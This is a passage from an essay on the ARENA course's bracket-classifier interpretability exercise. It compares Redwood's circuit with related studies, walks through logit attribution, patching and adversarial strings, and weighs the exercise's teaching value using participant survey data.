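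Depth also mattered. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks tended towards it more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but the others towards counting. Redwood's circuit would therefore be a poor guide to what another network had learned, even one trained on the same task.

Li and colleagues disabled depth-tracking heads by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on the new strings were large. The change harmed networks with heads that consistently attend to horizon failures and helped those with heads that do so only when the string's final token is at one. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Redwood ran causal scrubbing only on random strings, so the same explanation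 could score quite differently on the adversarial strings that are hard for its network.

Attention patterns alone are an even weaker guide. Wen, Liu and colleagues had earlier trained two-layer transformers to predict the next bracket in strings with two kinds of bracket (*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, 2023). The networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Yet across 40 random starting points, their attention patterns on a test string differed from one another almost as much as random patterns (2.20 against 2.85 on the researchers' measure). The researchers also proved that a two-layer transformer can do the task with perfectly even attention. Redwood's account of head 0.0 has stronger support because it also draws on the vectors the head writes.

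The circuit most similar to Redwood's comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, which makes circuits easier to trace. One task was to close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list was nested. In the circuit they found, a head in layer 2 spreads its attention almost evenly over the preceding text and averages a signal that marks each `[`. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to the average, and the model outputs `]]` if the average is high enough. Redwood's network also averages and then applies a threshold, but it uses MLPs for the threshold and counts both opening and closing brackets.

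Gao and colleagues used their explanation to predict mistakes. An unmatched `[` in an earlier comment should raise the average, and it did make the model close a flat list with `]]`. A very long list should dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with a single `]`. Redwood's network has some protection against dilution, because a longer string can shrink $2p_i - 1$ but can't change its sign without changing which bracket is in the majority. OpenAI's model compares a positive average with a threshold above zero, so enough extra text will pull the average below the threshold.

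Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence of understanding than a loss that a constant guess can match. But Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. They tested the circuits by fixing everything outside them at its average value, and found it much harder to preserve performance when they swapped in values from other inputs instead.

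## What does the ARENA exercise teach, and what is its place in training researchers?

ARENA's students work backwards through the network, from the answer at position 0 to the head that reads the brackets. According to the outline in arena-in-12-weeks, the exercise has three main sections: "Bracket classifier", "Moving backwards" and "Understanding the total elevation circuit". Adversarial strings come afterwards as optional extras.

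### Writing the rule by hand

Students first write the bracket rule as code, counting from the right, and mark each string for total elevation failures (unequal counts of opening and closing brackets) and negative failures. These two marks sort the strings into four groups, which students use to colour their later plots. Because the groups come from the rule and not from the network's behaviour, a clean separation on a plot is informative. Counting from the left would mark `(()(()` only as a total elevation failure, although head 2.1 should also react to it.

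### From the answer to two heads

Subtracting the final linear layer's weights for "balanced" from its weights for "unbalanced" gives a vector $u$. The unbalanced logit minus the balanced logit is $u \cdot \text{LN}(x)$ plus a constant, where $x$ is the final residual stream at position 0. Since $x$ is a sum of contributions from the model's components, this difference would split exactly into one number per component, plus the constant, without LayerNorm.

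This problem is not peculiar to brackets. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describe LayerNorm as a hindrance to mechanistic interpretability generally, and they worked on removing it from language models as large as GPT-2 XL. ARENA's students leave it in place and approximate it. They can fit a matrix $L$ by least squares so that $\text{LN}(x)$ is close to $Lx$ plus a constant over many strings. Then

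$$u \cdot \text{LN}(x) \approx \sum_k (L^{\top}u)\cdot x_k + \text{constant},$$

where $x_k$ is the contribution of component $k$. The vector $L^{\top}u$ is the "unbalanced" direction, and each component's score is how far its output points that way. Apart from fixed biases there are ten scores for each string: one for the starting vector, six for the heads and three for the MLPs.

The approximation is imperfect because LayerNorm rescales each vector according to its own size, which a linear map can't do. Suppose a head adds 3 units along the "unbalanced" direction and everything else adds 4 units at right angles to it. The total has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 (ignoring LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean), the head accounts for 0.6. If everything else adds 8 units, the same output from the head accounts for only about 0.35. A linear map assigns the head the same contribution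 in both cases. That is tolerable if the size of the vector varies little between strings, which students can check by seeing how well the fitted map predicts the real output.

This is direct logit attribution, and it picks out heads 2.0 and 2.1, the last step of each branch. It doesn't show how the output would change if either head's output changed, because the last MLP runs after both and could amplify or cancel what they write. It also leaves out head 0.0's tally at position 1, which affects the output only through later components. A student who ranked components by this measure alone could easily discard head 0.0, which does the counting.

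### Back through head 2.0

Head 2.0's attention pattern shows that its information comes mainly from position 1. The pattern doesn't show what the head takes from there, so students carry the "unbalanced" direction back through the head:

$$u_1 = L_2^{\top}\,W_{OV}^{\top}\,(L^{\top}u).$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is head 2.0's OV map and $L_2$ is a second linear approximation, this one for the LayerNorm before the layer 2 heads. The result is the direction at position 1 that head 2.0 turns into evidence for "unbalanced". Students can score everything that writes to position 1 before layer 2 against this new direction, as they did at position 0. Any error in the first approximation carries over into the second, so the scores become less reliable with each step back.

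Students next examine the MLPs in layers 0 and 1. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, each of which adds its activation $a_k$ times a fixed vector $v_k$. A neuron's contribution is therefore $a_k(v_k \cdot u_1)$, which students can plot against the open-proportion $p_1$ for each of the 112 neurons in the two layers. A curve that turns sharply near $p_1 = 0.5$ is a candidate for the thresholding step. Plotting $a_k$ alone would be less useful. The tally lies along a single direction in the residual stream, so any neuron with some weight on that direction will vary with $p_1$, including neurons whose output head 2.0 doesn't use. The factor $v_k \cdot u_1$ filters those out, but it doesn't prove that the remaining neurons are necessary.

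The exercise ends with head 0.0, and identifying what this head does takes two measurements. From a given position, it attends roughly evenly to the rest of the string, but a head that averages almost anything could do the same. Its OV map sends `(` and `)` in opposite directions, which is consistent with comparing brackets over any stretch of the string. Together, the two measurements show that the head compares the two kinds of bracket from a given position to the right-hand end.

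arena-in-12-weeks tells its readers to stop at this point. Students who follow that plan trace the count branch from end to end, but not the horizon branch, which was also the part that Redwood's researchers found hardest to explain.

### Patching and adversarial strings

The guide classifies both direct logit attribution and fits between activations and a hypothesised quantity as correlational evidence. That slightly undersells direct logit attribution, which describes a sum the network really computes, up to the LayerNorm approximation. But neither method changes anything inside the network, so neither shows how the rest of the network would respond to a change.

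*Finding circuits in language models*, the week on language models in the arena-in-12-weeks course guide, distinguishes two ways to use activation patching. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted input into a clean run, to test whether the original activation was necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

The strings `(())` and `()))` make a convenient pair because they have the same length and the same first bracket, and `()))` fails only the count test. Noising runs the network on `(())` but replaces head 0.0's output at position 1 with its output on `()))`. If the circuit is right, the MLPs will detect unequal counts and the answer should change to "unbalanced". Denoising runs the network on `()))` with head 0.0's output at position 1 taken from `(())`. The network should then classify `()))` as balanced,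 even though it has three closing brackets and only one opening bracket, because the horizon test passes and the patched output indicates equal counts.

If the first swap worked and the second didn't, head 0.0's output would be necessary, but something else would also carry the count. There is some reason to expect this, because randomly replacing the output lowered the score by only a few points in Redwood's scrubbing experiments. arena-in-12-weeks recommends a patching check on head 0.0 but reports no result.

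Adversarial strings test the explanation through the model's behaviour. The circuit suggests which strings to try, because head 0.0 writes the proportion of opening brackets, and a small surplus barely changes that proportion in a long string. If 36 balanced brackets are added to the right of `())(`, position 4 is still the only one that fails the horizon test, but it now has 19 opening brackets out of 37, so $2p_4 - 1$ falls from 1 to 1/37. The leftward leak in head 0.0 weakens the signal further. A leak of 7.5% would cancel it, and Redwood measured a smaller leak in its network.

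If the network misclassified such strings more often than other strings of the same length, that would be good evidence for the account of head 0.0. If it didn't, the MLPs might be good at detecting small surpluses. A misclassified string found by random search is weaker evidence, because nobody predicted the error.

### Its place in the course

The bracket exercise is now optional. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, a course unit that draws on ARENA's chapter, has building a transformer and an introduction to interpretability tools in its main list, and puts the bracket classifier under optional resources, with modular arithmetic and a circuit from GPT-2. ARENA doesn't include brackets in the topics it lists for the interpretability week of its January 2026 programme, or in those it lists for June 2026. That week lasts five days, and several June participants said that they or others had got only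 about halfway through the material, so probably few in-person students reach the bracket network.

*How ARENA course material gets made* describes McDougall's method, which is to start from existing code, replicate the result, and turn the replication into exercises, with hints where the replicator got stuck. Each section should end in something satisfying, preferably a plot or some model output. A good topic should be an active area of research, teach theory and coding together, and need little computing power. The bracket network does well on teaching and computing power. It does less well as an active area of research, increasingly so as ARENA has added material on newer methods such as linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) and attribution graphs (maps of how internal features influence one another).

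The same account gives a reason for leaving out Redwood's main test. McDougall considered a set of exercises on what the post calls "causal tracing", though the description fits causal scrubbing. The bracket classifier would have been the obvious model for the set, but McDougall decided against writing it because Redwood's published work on the network was very long and depended on details of that one model, and because the method demanded careful execution without many distinct ideas to learn. This is a sensible teaching decision, but it means students can finish the main exercise with a convincing explanation of the count branch and never see how much worse that explanation does under a strict test.

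ARENA used to tell students to write the code without AI assistance. Since early 2026 it has leaned towards letting them use language models to work faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Students therefore learn less from writing the short functions in the bracket set and more from deciding which conclusions each plot supports.

### Do students learn to find circuits?

ARENA's reports contain no outcome data for the bracket exercise. The closest data are participants' self-ratings, out of ten, from before and after the whole programme.

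| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's content alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Chose interpretability as their favourite part | 15 of 29 | 9 of 26 |

These large gains in confidence are weak evidence of skill, because participants rated themselves at the end of an enjoyable programme, with no comparison group and no test. ARENA tried to check for misjudgment by asking participants how accurate their initial ratings had been, but this check also relied on self-assessment. In the first group, about equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the second, most thought theirs had been broadly accurate.

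When O'Rourke and McDougall reviewed the programme's second run in 2023, interpretability was its best-reviewed chapter, with a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. But they wanted a way to measure learning that didn't rely on self-reports, such as scoring participants on the open-ended exercises. Three years later, ARENA's reports still rest mainly on surveys. It would be easy to test learning directly with small networks, by giving students one they haven't seen and scoring their predictions about which inputs it gets wrong.

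### Later problems of the same kind

ARENA's own monthly problems come close to such a test. O'Rourke and McDougall describe the series, collected in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, as a companion to the interpretability chapter. Unlike in the guided exercise, solvers choose their own methods. The series inspired at least one learner to return to brackets. *Circuit Tea Leaves 1 Valid Parentheses Classifier*, a study of a transformer trained on a modified bracket-matching task, calls the monthly challenges a huge influence.

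Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* continue the format, and each puzzle comes with trained weights and a starter notebook. In one, the network reads ten symbols and predicts how many are distinct. In another, it finds the largest number in a list.

A palindrome problem in *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* is a harder test. The solver must work out how a small classifier recognises palindromes, then set the weights of one attention head by hand to supply a missing piece of the mechanism. This is much harder to fake than a written explanation. The equivalent for brackets would be to replace head 0.0 with a head that attends equally to its own position and every position to its right, and writes exactly opposite vectors for `(` and `)`, then check whether the rest of the network still works.

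Even very small networks are hard to understand completely. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of such networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and it says it more or less fully understands only the models with up to 32 parameters. The three MLPs in ARENA's bracket checkpoint alone have 18,816 weights, not counting biases. The bracket network seems well understood only by a much looser standard, under which it is enough to name the main components and say roughly what each one does.

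### Is complete reverse-engineering worth practising?

The main reason to practise on small networks is feedback. The right answer is known, the circuits tend to be clean, and a learner can disprove a wrong hypothesis within minutes on an ordinary computer. O'Rourke and McDougall give similar reasons why interpretability took up a large share of ARENA's time in 2023: it has good feedback loops, needs little computing power or prior knowledge, and has plenty of open problems. They also thought the share was too large, and suspected that the field was popular with newcomers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much teaching material for it.

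The usual objection is that toy problems are absorbing and can easily become irrelevant to real language models. This objection has grown stronger as leading researchers have given up on complete explanations as their main goal. Neel Nanda, whose tutorials underlie several of ARENA's sections, moved away from that goal in his 2025 advice to researchers. Anthropic's interpretability team has since done the same. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) describes the team's shift towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but is making progress on tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. One of ARENA's June 2026 participants asked whether the course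 should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given where the industry is heading.

This is a good reason not to spend months on bracket networks, but a weaker reason not to spend a day or two. A tool that describes a model's activity in words also produces hypotheses that may be nearly right. If it reported that head 2.0 "checks whether the counts are equal", most plots would be consistent with that, and it would take a string like `)()(` to expose the error. The skill of finding such strings should carry over to larger models better than the circuit itself does. Students would practise it most in the patching and adversarial-string parts of the exercise, but those are the parts they are most likely to skip.
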